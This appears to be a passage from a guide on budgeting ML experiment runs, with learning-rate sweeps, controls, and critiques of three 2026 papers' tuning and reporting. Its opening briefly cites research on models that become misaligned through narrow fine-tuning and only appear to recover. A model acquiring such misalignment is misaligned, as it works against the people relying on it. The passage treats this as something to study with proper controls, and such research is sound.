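Once an effect is clear, the remaining budget is best spent on finding out whether it comes from the supposed cause. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models that had become misaligned through narrow training seemed to recover after only a few examples of good behaviour. When the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data while keeping its meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery instead. A 48-run design can include controls for this kind of artefact:

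| Stage | Runs | Full-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Search: five rates × three run lengths, one seed | 15 | 7 |
| Fresh seeds at the most damaging realistic setting | 8 | 8 |
| Control data without the supposed cause, same setting | 8 | 8 |
| Original data with its wording and format changed | 8 | 8 |
| Second model: same search, then five runs each on original and control data | 25 | 17 |
| Total | 64 | 48 |

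Eight runs per group can detect a difference of about 3.2 points on the first model, and five can detect about 4.4 points on the second. The claim is only that the effect occurs at this setting, so the control data doesn't need a separate search, and the result doesn't show how often people would encounter the effect in ordinary use.

### Three published sweeps

In *PACZERO*, Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed four variants of a method for fine-tuning a model without revealing which half of a pool of records it used. They tested the variants in 16 settings, combining two tasks, four models, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In each setting they tried three to seven learning rates on one variant with one seed, then used the best rate for the other three variants. Every chosen rate did better than the next rate tested on either side, so the sweeps pass the edge rule.

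Sharing a learning rate could have biased the comparison, but the bias probably favored the variant used to tune it. With the strictest privacy setting, that variant replaces uncertain updates with coin flips, while a rival method takes a majority vote. The rival did better in 14 of the 16 settings despite this likely disadvantage. Three seeds per setting are too few to establish most of these differences individually, so the consistency across settings is better evidence.

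The comparison with ordinary, non-private training is weaker. Ertan and colleagues gave this baseline its own learning-rate search, but in 14 settings they report only one run of it, compared with three of each variant. A baseline shared by four methods should have more runs than each of them. The comparison also depends on run length. On one question-answering task with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the majority-vote variant beat the baseline by 1.9 points at 1,000 steps. At 4,000 steps, with one run of each, it was 4.6 points behind.

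Selecting on a single seed is also risky in some of these settings. For Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on sentiment classification, the majority-vote variant's three final scores were 91.4%, 86.1% and 90.6%. Validation accuracy in that setting was 87.8% at a learning rate of 1e-3, but 68.0% at half that rate and 69.6% at double, so a sweep with rates a factor of √10 apart could have missed the peak. Ordinary fine-tuning probably works over a wider range of learning rates, because the method used here estimates gradients by comparing losses after small random changes to the weights.

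The paper gives an unusually complete account of its compute use. Reproducing every reported number takes about 3,600 GPU-hours, including 920 for the learning-rate sweeps. The whole project used about 8,000 GPU-hours, including failed and exploratory runs.

*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (Shen and Li, 2026) had an even tighter budget per setting. Shen and Li pre-trained small language models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and compared computing gradients through the last four repetitions with computing them through the last eight. Stopping at four is faster, so that version got more training steps in the same time. The search covered both versions, two training budgets, three learning rates and two seeds, which took 24 runs and about 312 GPU-hours. They chose each rate by average validation loss, then trained two new seeds at the chosen rates.

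At the smaller budget, both versions did best at 0.016, the highest rate tried. By the edge rule, the search should have continued to higher rates. But a parabola through the three average losses puts the best rates at about 0.015 and 0.012, just inside the grid, so stopping there probably did little harm. Four more runs at 0.032 would have shown whether that rate was better, using about 21 GPU-hours, or 7% of the compute used for the search.

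Separate confirmation runs make the main result more credible. With fresh seeds, the faster version won at the smaller budget and narrowly lost at the larger one. Two seeds aren't enough to establish that the order reverses, and the faster version still won at the larger budget in both runs of a bigger model. Shen and Li claim only that its advantage shrinks at the larger budget, which happened in every pair of runs they compared across budgets. They state that their confidence intervals account for the choice of test text but not for variation between seeds.

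The safety example, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, had more runs but initially used most of them to repeat the same settings with different seeds. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for its prompt classifiers, using up to 15 seeds for each combination of model, training method and output format. At the planned learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points wherever the models trained on the label alone. Repeating runs at those rates made the estimate of the gap more precise but couldn't show that the learning rates had caused it.

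The researchers then chose both learning rates by the same search on one of the two model types, and the gap closed. They had decided in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent, so they could claim equivalence, not just that they had found no difference. They did not repeat the search on the other model type, where the learning rates may also explain the gap. Using a few of the initial runs to test more learning rates instead of more seeds would have exposed the problem earlier.

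### What a paper should state

A reader can check how a project divided its runs if the paper gives five facts:

- **Ranges:** the lowest and highest value and the spacing of every setting searched, for each condition, with a note of any choice at the edge of its range.
- **All runs:** the number planned, finished, failed and stopped early, with a score for each finished run.
- **Selection rule:** the score and data used to choose each setting, when the researchers fixed the rule, and which conditions inherited a setting from another.
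- **Seeds:** which seeds the researchers used for selection and which for the reported result, and what each seed changes. In *PACZERO*, for example, the three seeds change the training records but not the random directions of the updates.
- **Total cost:** the compute for selection, confirmation and evaluation, including failed and exploratory runs.
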